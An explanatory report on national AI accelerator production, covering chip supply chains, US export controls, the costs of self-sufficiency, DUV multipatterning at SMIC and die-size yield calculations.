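# Building national AI chip production and checking the security of imported AI chips

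## The parts of an AI accelerator and who makes them

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic behind AI models, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The best-known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. China's main alternative is Huawei's Ascend line. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026 and Huawei 1.5 million.

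An AI accelerator is several pieces of silicon in one package, although people call it a "chip". The logic die does the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it feed it data. An interposer underneath, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, connects the die to the memory. Each accelerator in Nvidia's Blackwell generation has two logic dies and eight memory stacks.

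No country makes all of those parts and the machinery and software they depend on by itself. A government that wants its own AI computing power therefore has to work out how soon domestic factories could produce accelerators, and decide how far to trust the foreign ones it runs until then. For both, it needs to know who makes each part and how many other companies could make it.

### Design software and licensed circuits

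Engineers describe what a chip's circuits should do by writing code in a specialised language. Electronic design automation (EDA) software translates that code into logic gates, places the gates, routes the wires between them and checks the result. Nobody could do this by hand, because a flagship chip has 50 to 200 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits, and at the most advanced factories a layout must satisfy more than 25,000 manufacturing rules. The designer then sends the finished layout file to the factory. Reaching that point takes one to two years, most of it spent proving that the design works, because a mistake found only in finished silicon costs $50–100 million and adds a delay of 6 to 12 months.

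*EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, puts three companies' combined share of the market for chip design software at over 85%. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and the German group Siemens owns the third. The market tracker TrendForce forecast a lower combined share of 75% for 2025, with Cadence at 32%, Synopsys at 30% and Siemens at 13%. SemiAnalysis's figure may be higher partly because it counts Ansys, a simulation company that Synopsys bought in July 2025, as part of Synopsys.

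Either total overstates the choice of individual tools. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, Siemens has over 85% of the market for software that checks a layout against the factory's rules, and Synopsys has over 90% of the market for software that checks signal timing. Factories tell their customers which checking tools to use, so a designer can't simply switch to a home-grown one. Most licences are subscriptions, and a customer who stops paying loses access. A customer would presumably also lose access if the vendor's government forbade the vendor to renew the subscription.

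Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks, such as processor cores and the interfaces that connect a chip to memory, from companies like Synopsys, Cadence and Britain's Arm. A domestically designed accelerator can therefore contain a fair amount of circuitry designed abroad.

### The foundry and its machines

A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Its central process is lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern from a plate called a mask onto a silicon wafer coated in light-sensitive material. Chemicals then etch the pattern into the surface. The factory repeats these steps layer by layer until the wafer carries many identical dies.

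Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. A factory without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by splitting one layer's pattern over several DUV exposures. But each extra exposure takes machine time and increases the chance that the layers will be misaligned.

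Foundries sell their manufacturing in generations, called process nodes, with names like "7 nm" and "3 nm". These names haven't matched any actual length on the chip for years. The important difference between nodes is how densely they pack transistors. Epoch AI gives a density of about 224 million transistors per square millimetre for the 3 nm process that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, will use, compared with 113 million for the best process that SMIC, China's leading foundry, has in mass production.

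Yield is the share of manufactured dies that work. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites industry insiders who estimate that making advanced chips with older lithography tools yields only about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. By that estimate, SMIC gets half as many working dies from a wafer as it otherwise might.

Manufacturing is even more concentrated than design software. The Taiwanese company TSMC took 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, followed by South Korea's Samsung with 6% and SMIC with 5%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. TSMC's share of accelerator dies is probably higher, because the foundry market includes many older, simpler chips. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have 44% of a wider market in 2026, one that also includes companies that manufacture chips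 of their own design. That figure is less useful for a country looking for a company to make its accelerator.

Foundries depend on toolmakers for their lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It also leads in DUV machines, which the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon sell too. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* puts China's imports of immersion systems, the most capable type of DUV machine, at roughly 90 a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of them.

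Lithography is only one step in a chip factory, and other big toolmakers include Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The broker Bernstein, cited in the Hindustan Times article, estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary working-memory (DRAM) dies. Stacking saves space, and placing the stack right next to the logic die allows thousands of short, fine wires to connect the two. An accelerator with slower memory spends more time waiting for data, however fast its logic die is.

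Three companies share nearly all of the HBM market. For the second quarter of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives 50% to SK hynix and 33% to Samsung, both South Korean, and 18% to the American company Micron (figures are rounded). The order is less settled than in foundries, since a year earlier SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, but in both years a buyer who couldn't deal with South Korea or the United States had almost no one to buy from.

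China's CXMT is the obvious candidate for a fourth HBM supplier. It had 9% of the overall DRAM market in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). But Epoch AI describes CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC, as only beginning to expand HBM production, with technology about two generations behind the leaders.

Advanced packaging joins logic dies and memory stacks closely enough for them to work as one accelerator. Lithography machines can't print a logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so a designer who wants a bigger accelerator has to put several dies side by side and wire them together. If the joining fails, the manufacturer loses every good die and memory stack in that package.

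TSMC also leads in packaging. It calls its process CoWoS, and Zeng reports that the company has raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month. Specialist assembly companies do similar work, and the largest are ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States. For Nvidia's accelerators, though, the same company usually makes the logic dies and then packages them, so one earthquake, blockade or change of policy could disrupt both stages.

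### Boards, firmware and programming software

A finished accelerator goes onto a server board with ordinary processors, network chips, power circuits and a small controller that lets operators manage the machine remotely. Many companies can do this work. Nvidia says in the *Business* section of its annual report that its platforms are available from virtually every major server maker. It delivers them as modules, larger subsystems or whole racks. A Blackwell rack links 72 GPUs with 36 ordinary processors. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of the assembly. Buyers have more choice at this stage than at any earlier one, but more companies also handle the hardware before it reaches them.

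Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages a device. The accelerator, the remote-management controller and the network cards usually each have their own. The maker normally signs its firmware with a secret cryptographic key, and the device will not run firmware without that signature. This prevents attackers from loading their own versions. It also means that only the maker can supply updates for as long as the device is in use, regardless of the maker's market share.

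Programmers also need software tools to write programs for the accelerator. A country could in principle replace every physical part in the supply chain and still find that its programmers prefer other accelerators. Nvidia introduced its software, CUDA, in 2006 and counts over 7.5 million developers who use CUDA and its other tools. More than half of Nvidia's engineers work on software. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, dates from 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend accelerators, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia.

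### US export controls since 2022

The United States began restricting sales of Nvidia's most advanced accelerators to China in August 2022. From that October, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gradually widened the controls to cover chipmaking equipment and, in December 2024, HBM. The department has still approved sales of about 880,000 less advanced accelerators to Chinese buyers, including Nvidia's H200, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. The US also relies on allies to restrict manufacturing tools. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019 and top-end DUV machines since 2023, and the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would restrict most of the remaining DUV machines. Foreign foundries must presume that certain advanced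 logic chips are restricted data-centre chips unless the designer has US approval or the foundry can show otherwise. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 leaves them fewer ways to show this, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The same rule covers rented computing, which BIS (2026) describes as a way around the limits on physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence to send accelerators to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. They also need one for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying US-headquartered company.

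### Stopped deliveries and altered deliveries

A country that buys any of these parts depends on the supplier in two ways. The supplier or its government can stop deliveries, or the supplier can deliver parts that someone has tampered with. For example, an accelerator could contain a backdoor, which is a hidden way to access or control the hardware without the owner's consent.

How soon a halt in deliveries hurts a buyer depends on the part. Accelerators already in a data centre keep running. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out only in 2026. Lithography machines need maintenance by their maker's engineers. According to IO+, yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped providing it. The exporting country may also keep some control over chips after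 they are sold. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), accelerators already installed in a foreign data centre can come under the November rule if the operator later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold.

Tampering may show no signs for years, and the usual remedies for a shortage don't protect against it. Stockpiling, for example, doesn't help if the parts have been altered.

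Huawei's Ascend 910C, its most capable accelerator of 2025, shows that securing the supply of a chip and making sure nothing is hidden in it are separate problems. Huawei designed the chip in China, so Nvidia could neither refuse to sell it nor hide anything in it. But a teardown cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Huawei had stockpiled large quantities of both, partly through smuggling. This largely secured its supply for 2025, since nobody could take back dies already in a Chinese warehouse.

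Designing the chip itself did not protect Huawei from tampering at the foundry. A foundry receives the complete layout and prepares the masks from it, so someone there could add or change a circuit before the first wafer was processed, and every die made from those masks would carry the change. There is no public evidence that anyone at TSMC did this. To check, Huawei's engineers would have had to examine the finished dies, and their one advantage would have been knowing what the circuit was supposed to look like.

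A country can also address security before supply. Huawei relies much more on SMIC for the newer Ascend 950, which removes the opportunity to alter the logic die at a foreign foundry but makes the chip harder to supply. Huawei shrank the two logic dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect and SMIC's process is less mature than TSMC's. SMIC also still depends on imported DUV machines to print the dies.

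## Choosing how much to make at home

A government planning a national supply of accelerators has roughly five options, ranging from buying foreign chips in bulk to building the machines that make them. One is to rely on a domestic foundry that uses imported tools, as Huawei increasingly does.

| Option | Cut-offs it survives | Tampering it rules out | Rough cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import and stockpile | An end to sales, until the stock wears out or becomes too slow | Changes to chips made after the purchase | $1–5 billion per 100,000 accelerators; months |
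| Design at home, manufacture abroad | A foreign chip company's refusal to sell, but not a foundry's | A backdoor that a foreign chip company designed in | Hundreds of millions of dollars; one to two years for the design, then manufacturing |
| Host a foreign-owned factory | A blockade or earthquake abroad, but not an order from the owner's government | Tampering in transit, if packaging is also local | A share of tens of billions; about five years |
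| Own the factory, import its tools | A foreign foundry's refusal, and a halt in tool servicing for a year or so | Changes by a foreign foundry | Tens of billions; probably longer than hosting |
| Make the tools too | A halt in tool supplies | Sabotage through foreign machines and their software | Hundreds of billions; a decade or more |

Each row describes one option by itself. A country that hosts a TSMC factory making Nvidia's designs, for example, still can't rule out a backdoor in those designs. The table covers only the logic die, and a country would have to choose separately for memory and packaging.

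The costs are order-of-magnitude estimates. The stockpile price comes from a letter by the US congressman Gregory Meeks, quoted in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military edge*. He valued a sale of "tens of thousands" of accelerators to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia at about $1 billion, or roughly $10,000–50,000 each. The time estimate for hosting comes from CreditSights' *US Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency Strategy*. The research firm thinks the United States could meet half its own chip needs in about five years, mostly because TSMC is building six factories in Arizona.

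A stockpile gives limited protection against tampering, because the seller can't alter hardware it has already delivered. A country that buys before a dispute therefore has less to fear than one that buys during it. But any backdoor already in the chips stays there, and the maker can still withhold firmware updates.

A country that hosts a foreign company's chip factory has less control over it than it may seem. Its police could seize the building, but the country would then have to run the factory without the owner's engineers, process recipes or suppliers.

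A country that made its own tools would still need raw materials. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each part of the supply chain is by adding the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, scores close to 9,800 because nearly all of it comes from China. It is a by-product of aluminium ores and isn't geologically rare, so other countries could build refineries if they were willing to pay for them.

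### How dependent countries are today

Most governments start below even the first option, because the accelerators their companies use belong to someone else. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, split the problem into three questions: how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supplied the accelerators.

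They answered these questions for nine cloud providers with about 70% of the market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found accelerators in 132 of the providers' 225 "cloud regions" (clusters of large, linked data centres). The 132 regions were spread across 33 countries, with 27 regions in the European Union, 26 in the United States and 22 in China. Although the European Union hosted 27, European companies ran only six of the 132, compared with 87 for US companies and 39 for Chinese companies, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development*. On the third question, only the United States and China hosted accelerators from their own suppliers. *Just 32 countries have an AI data center* (Keegan, 2025) puts US companies' share of the world's accelerators at 95.5%.

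The counting method behind that last figure, described in OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, records the types of accelerator each region offers. A region with a few hundred accelerators therefore counts as much as one with 100,000, and private clusters aren't counted.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) measured investment value instead. They collected 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the US share of the value was 56%. The true shares could be higher, because the researchers couldn't identify an operator for 36% of the total value. Their search ended in 2024, so it misses two years of rapid building.

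A country can host far more AI computing power than it controls. Researchers at the University of Oxford estimate in *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026) that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing power but has sovereign control of only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through their own management software. If those companies or their governments withdrew access, the servers in Britain might be unusable.

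Cloud companies and chipmakers now sell "sovereign" packages to worried governments. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these packages give buyers more control over infrastructure and data, but often change the form of their dependence without ending it.

### How quickly access changes

The rules for selling Nvidia's H200 to China changed several times in a year. President Trump cleared the chip for sale in December 2025. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. One condition, published in the Federal Register, caps a product's shipments to China at half the volume that US customers receive.

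Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of about 880,000 accelerators to China, roughly a quarter of the 3.4 million that chipmakers had asked to sell. A Chinese planner who counted these approvals as supply would have badly overestimated it. In July, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that H200 exports so far were "minimal", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that some approved orders in the records Congress released are still marked "not shipped". Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* notes that Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

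Chinese companies could also rent accelerators abroad. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that rented foreign machines could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The November rule restricts these rentals too, and data centres already serving Chinese companies above its threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The restrictions could still change, since BIS is taking public comments for 60 days.

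The rule also affects countries that are not its main target. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* quotes the adviser Matthias Hendrichs, who expects delays of months for new projects with Chinese links. He says those affected include anyone in the region who wants to own their chips, such as telecoms companies, research institutes and sovereign AI projects. Customers who rent from an American cloud company will notice less, because US-headquartered companies are exempt. So in Singapore or Malaysia, trying to become more independent now makes it harder to get chips.

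A country can also lose access to finished AI models. In June 2026, US export controls forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. The US government then restored access for trusted partners through exemptions, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes.

### The case for self-sufficiency

These episodes are the main argument for making accelerators at home. Akimitsu adds an economic reason to worry more about an embargo than about high prices. An input such as gallium is a small share of an accelerator's cost, so even a large rise in its price barely affects the final price. But if an embargo cuts off the input, the factory can't make the accelerator.

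A country that sells something scarce can also bargain with it. Chatham House gives the example of the Netherlands, where ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines. This is an argument for being very good at one part of the supply chain, which is much cheaper than doing everything. But the monopoly didn't free the Netherlands from American pressure. The Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to China, as the United States wanted.

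Another argument is that chipmakers learn by producing. A protected home market gives domestic companies customers for their early, worse chips, and the revenue and experience help them make better ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, uses a version of this argument against export controls. According to The Korea Times, he argues that bans force Chinese rivals to innovate, while sales keep China dependent on American technology. Huang has an interest in selling more chips, but there is a stronger objection to his argument. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already aims for self-reliance and limits foreign companies' access to the market as domestic ones improve. On that view, American sales would supply chips that China can't yet make for a few years, without changing that policy.

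### The case against

The best-known cost estimate comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021) by the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. It estimated that making every region self-sufficient in chips would have required at least $1 trillion in extra upfront investment and made chips 35–65% more expensive. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), a briefing by the consultancy BCG, gives a range of $900–1,225 billion upfront, plus $45–125 billion a year in higher operating costs.

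The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) says today's prices are 35–65% lower than they would be with fully local supply chains, while BCG's briefing puts the reduction at 25–40%. BCG's figure matches the original estimate, which was that self-sufficiency would raise prices by 35–65%. If a $100 chip would cost $135–165 under self-sufficiency, trade makes it about 26–39% cheaper.

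The trillion-dollar estimate covers every kind of chip in every region, rather than just one country's accelerators, so one country's share might be a couple of hundred billion dollars. A programme that made only accelerators would need less factory space but would still need the most difficult machines, which cost about the same to develop whether a country builds ten or a hundred. The estimate also predates the AI boom and comes from companies that profit from global trade.

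Much of that money would pay for work that someone else has already done. For example, several countries would each develop their own lithography machine, using engineers who could have been improving the existing one. The leading companies would also keep improving, so a factory that took eight years to match TSMC's current technology would then be eight years behind, unless TSMC had slowed down.

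For these reasons, several policy groups recommend depending on other countries more carefully instead. Brookings (2026) calls this "managed interdependence", which means listing the dependencies at each layer, finding more suppliers and partners, and using technical standards that make it easier to switch. The World Bank points out that computing power is easy to trade across borders, so a government should check whether a domestic data centre is worth its cost. *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (International Center for Law and Economics, 2026) advises Europe to speed up permits and power supply for data centres and to strengthen its position inside the American-led system. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* also rejects isolation, arguing that no state can maximise domestic control, access to the best technology and coherent policy at once.

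The weakness of this advice is that switching suppliers doesn't help much when they all follow the same government's rules. TSMC, Samsung and ASML are in three countries, but US export controls or US pressure affect what all of them sell. Singapore has good relations with Washington but still faces new licence requirements. Even so, a country of Singapore's size can't build a whole chip industry, so it can realistically consider only the cheaper options in the table. China has the money and engineers for the expensive options, and much less reason to trust American suppliers.

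### Military and commercial demand

How much a country needs to make at home also depends on who will use the chips. Armed forces rarely publish how many accelerators they use, but the number is probably small compared with commercial demand. A drone can run a trained AI model on a small chip, and analysing satellite images takes far less computing power than serving hundreds of millions of consumers. If China's armed forces wanted 50,000 accelerators a year (an invented figure), that would be about 3% of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2026 production.

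Military users may also be able to manage with older chips. Meeks's letter quotes the US Justice Department's description of the H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell, as "integral to modern military applications". Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, claimed in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that advanced AI chips drive everything on the battlefields in Iran, Russia and Ukraine, but even if they do, armies may not need very many of them.

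A small domestic production line on an older process might meet the military's needs, and it would be easier to guard against tampering than a large one. Commercial users are harder to satisfy, because an AI company with slow accelerators pays more for electricity and competes with foreign companies that can buy the newest ones.

The two kinds of demand overlap, though. More than 30% of the accelerators that BIS approved for China were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, but most of their business is commercial. If armed forces came to depend on the most capable AI models, they would need the huge clusters that train those models, and the small production line would no longer be enough.

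### A five-year stockpile compared with a factory

Suppose a country can either buy 100,000 of today's best accelerators now or build a factory that will make 100,000 a year. The factory opens after three years, which is optimistic, and its accelerators are always four years behind the best foreign ones. Assume the speed of the best accelerators doubles every two years and no accelerators break. One unit of computing is the work one of today's best accelerators does in a year.

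The stockpile provides 100,000 units a year, or 500,000 over five years. The factory provides nothing for the first three years. The accelerators it makes in year four are about 71% as fast as today's best and run for an average of 1.5 years before the five years end, which gives about 106,000 units. Those it makes in year five match today's best but run for half a year on average, which adds 50,000. The factory's total is about 156,000 units, less than a third of the stockpile's.

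After that the factory gains quickly because it keeps adding faster accelerators, and its cumulative total overtakes the stockpile's during year seven. The assumed rate of improvement makes little difference. The factory would provide 125,000 units in the first five years if speed doubled every year and 169,000 if it doubled every three years, and it would overtake the stockpile in year seven in both cases. A delay in opening the factory matters much more, since with a five-year delay it would provide nothing in those five years.

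Neither option would keep a country at the frontier of AI. Hawkins and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years.

A country that fears an embargo in the next few years has good reason to buy a stockpile while it builds a factory. Chinese firms did something similar when they stockpiled foreign HBM while CXMT was still learning to make its own.

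## Making the logic dies: lithography, yield and factory time

In the comparison between a stockpile and a factory, the factory opens after three years. Factories for the most advanced chips usually take longer to open, and at first a new factory throws away many of the dies it makes.

### From an empty site to volume production

A chip factory starts with a building that has vibration-absorbing foundations and a clean room, where the air is filtered so well that dust almost never lands on a wafer. It also needs ultrapure water, special gases and very steady power. Engineers then install hundreds of machines, connect them and calibrate each one.

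Next the factory has to qualify its process by proving that it produces chips that work and last. Engineers run test wafers through hundreds of steps, measure whether the transistors behave as the design software predicts, and stress finished chips with heat and high voltage to simulate years of use. Customers repeat some of these tests with their own designs. Volume production begins only after these tests, usually at a poor yield, and engineers can take years to find which steps cause the remaining defects.

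TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021, received the first machines in December 2022 and started volume production in the last quarter of 2024. Installing the machines and getting the process to work therefore took about as long as putting up the building. TSMC had planned to start production in 2024. In mid-2023 it postponed the start to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers who knew how to install the equipment, but it then made up most of the lost time. The table compares this factory with three others, using dates that the companies and governments announced.

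| Factory | Finest process | Announced | Production planned for | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona (first factory) | 4 nm | May 2020 | 2024, later 2025 | Volume production in late 2024 |
| TSMC and partners, Kumamoto, Japan | 12 nm | November 2021 | End of 2024 | Volume production in December 2024 |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan | 2 nm | November 2022 | 2027 | Pilot line in April 2025 |
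| Tata, Gujarat, India | 28 nm | February 2024 | End of 2026 | Start of construction in 2024 |

Kumamoto took only about three years, but its process is too old for a competitive AI accelerator. Tata's process, which comes from the Taiwanese company Powerchip, is also too old. TSMC also had the advantage at both of its sites of copying processes that already worked in Taiwan.

Rapidus, which the Japanese government helped set up, has a harder job. Its process builds on IBM research, and nobody had used it for mass production before. Rapidus made its first working 2 nm transistors in July 2025, which leaves it about two years to turn them into a product customers can order in volume.

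### Printing fine patterns with DUV

A country without EUV machines has another problem, which is that the lines on an advanced chip are closer together than a DUV machine can print them. The distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern is called the pitch. The smallest pitch a machine can print in one exposure is

pitch = 2 × k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on how hard the factory pushes the process. In practice k can't go much below 0.28. The best DUV machines hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises their NA to 1.35 and gives them the name "immersion" machines. With a wavelength of 193 nm, their smallest pitch is about 80 nm. An EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 could reach 23 nm at the same k, although factories usually stop somewhat short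 of that.

To get below 80 nm with DUV, factories use a trick called self-aligned double patterning:

1. The lithography machine prints lines 80 nm apart in a temporary material.
2. Another machine coats them with a thin film, and an etching step removes the film everywhere except on the sides of the lines.
3. The factory dissolves the original lines. Each one leaves behind two thin walls of film, so the walls are 40 nm apart.
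4. The walls serve as the mask for etching the pattern into the chip.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 on the walls gives four lines for every printed one. The method makes only long parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into useful pieces.

SMIC relies heavily on this method for N+3, its best process in mass production. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut through a Huawei phone chip made with N+3 and measured its layers under an electron microscope. Some of the middle layers of wiring have a pitch of 80–82 nm, which is at the limit for a single exposure. Two lower layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, which are consistent with double patterning. The lowest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm and need quadruple patterning. The fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, also need quadruple patterning.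 Their pitch of about 32 nm is consistent with a printed pitch of 128 nm divided by four.

Each round of patterning adds coating, etching, cleaning and inspection, and any of these steps can leave a particle or remove too much material. If the film is slightly too thick, every line it produces has the wrong width. STEEL Team and colleagues found that the lowest wires on the Huawei chip alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide, which is a rough sign of the quadruple patterning. The lines align automatically, but the cuts have to land within a few nanometres of the right place.

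The extra work partly explains why SMIC's chips are expensive. Before N+3 went into production, people at Chinese chip-design companies told the Financial Times that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for similar processes. They also said that SMIC's 7 nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's (Tom's Hardware, *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*).

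But repeated patterning can't fully explain SMIC's low early yields, because TSMC's first 7 nm process also used only DUV, and TSMC sold it in huge volumes. TSMC had years of experience and unrestricted access to equipment makers, and SMIC has less of both. A country that starts with DUV can therefore hope for much better yields than SMIC's early ones, if it can still get help from the companies that made its machines.

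### SMIC's and Hua Hong's processes

N+3 has 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is half the density of TSMC's 3 nm process, N3P (224 million), but slightly more than that of N6 (108 million), an older TSMC process that does use EUV. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, based on TechInsights' own measurements of the same chip, reports that N+3 falls well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, though people sometimes call it a 5 nm process.

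Density also isn't the same as performance. An efficiency core in a current Apple phone chip does 20% more integer work than the fastest core in Huawei's chip and uses 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for the Huawei core. STEEL Team and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Huawei's core design and partly to SMIC's process. AI accelerators are designed very differently from phone chips, but a less efficient process would also raise a data centre's electricity bill.

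SMIC can probably increase transistor density further without EUV. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that its next process, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, but would need quadruple patterning on at least one more layer of wiring. A later process, N+5, could reach about 164 million by moving power connections to the back of the wafer, which would require SMIC to thin the wafer and align features on both sides. These are theoretical designs based on what other companies have done, and SMIC would have to make all of the changes work together. TSMC is also improving, and Epoch AI expects its best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

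Estimates of how many wafers SMIC can process differ a lot, and SMIC doesn't publish a figure that would resolve the difference. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast a capacity of 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a goal of increasing 7 and 5 nm capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of only about 20,000.

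SMIC is also about to stop being China's only 7 nm foundry. Huali, the contract chipmaking business of the state-owned Hua Hong Group, planned to have capacity for a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Reuters reporting in Hindustan Times' *China's Hua Hong readies 7 nm AI chip*. Huawei is collaborating on the process, and the Chinese accelerator designer Biren is using the line to make test chips.

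Huali began its 7 nm research only in 2025. It could move quickly partly because it didn't have to build a new factory and is using one in Shanghai that already makes 22 and 28 nm chips. Reuters couldn't establish where the 7 nm process came from. STEEL Team and colleagues say the Chinese government directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong. If they are right, Hua Hong started with a process that SMIC had already spent years improving. It would still have to make that process work on its own machines, and there is no public information about its yield.

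### Yield and the size of a die

A simple formula gives the yield of dies of different sizes on the same process:

Y = exp(−A × D)

If defects land at random, the share of dies that work is Y = exp(−A × D), where A is the area of one die and D is the defect density, meaning the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre of wafer. A × D is the average number of fatal defects per die, and exp(−A × D) is the chance that a die has none.

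Epoch AI applies this reasoning to a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 mm². It assumes that 70% of these dies work. The 70% is an illustration and doesn't come from a measurement of SMIC's production. Since 137 mm² is 1.37 cm²,

D = −ln(0.70) / 1.37 ≈ 0.26 defects per cm².

The table applies the same defect density to larger dies. A standard wafer is 300 mm across, and the count of dies per wafer accounts for incomplete dies at the wafer's edge.

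| Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| 800 mm² | 65 | 12% | 8 |

Doubling the area of a die squares its yield. An 800 mm² die works only if both of its 400 mm² halves are free of defects. Each half has a 35% chance of being defect-free, so the chance that both are is 35% × 35%, or about 12%.

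The table shows how much Huawei could gain by shrinking the Ascend 950's logic dies from 665 to 400 mm². A wafer would provide enough working dies for 25 accelerators instead of 7. Each accelerator would have 40% less logic silicon, so the number of accelerators overstates the benefit. But the total area of working silicon per wafer would still roughly double, from about 9,400 to about 20,200 mm².

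The table also shows why Huawei uses two dies per accelerator instead of one large one. Engineers can test the dies before packaging and join only good ones. A single 800 mm² die would have the same amount of logic as two 400 mm² dies, but a wafer would yield only 8 of the larger dies. Using two dies makes packaging more difficult and adds some delay whenever data passes between them.

Low transistor density makes low yield worse because it requires larger dies. A designer who moves a 400 mm² die from N3P to N+3 needs about 800 mm² for the same number of transistors. A wafer would hold fewer than half as many of the larger dies, and a smaller share of them would work even if SMIC had as few defects per square centimetre as TSMC.

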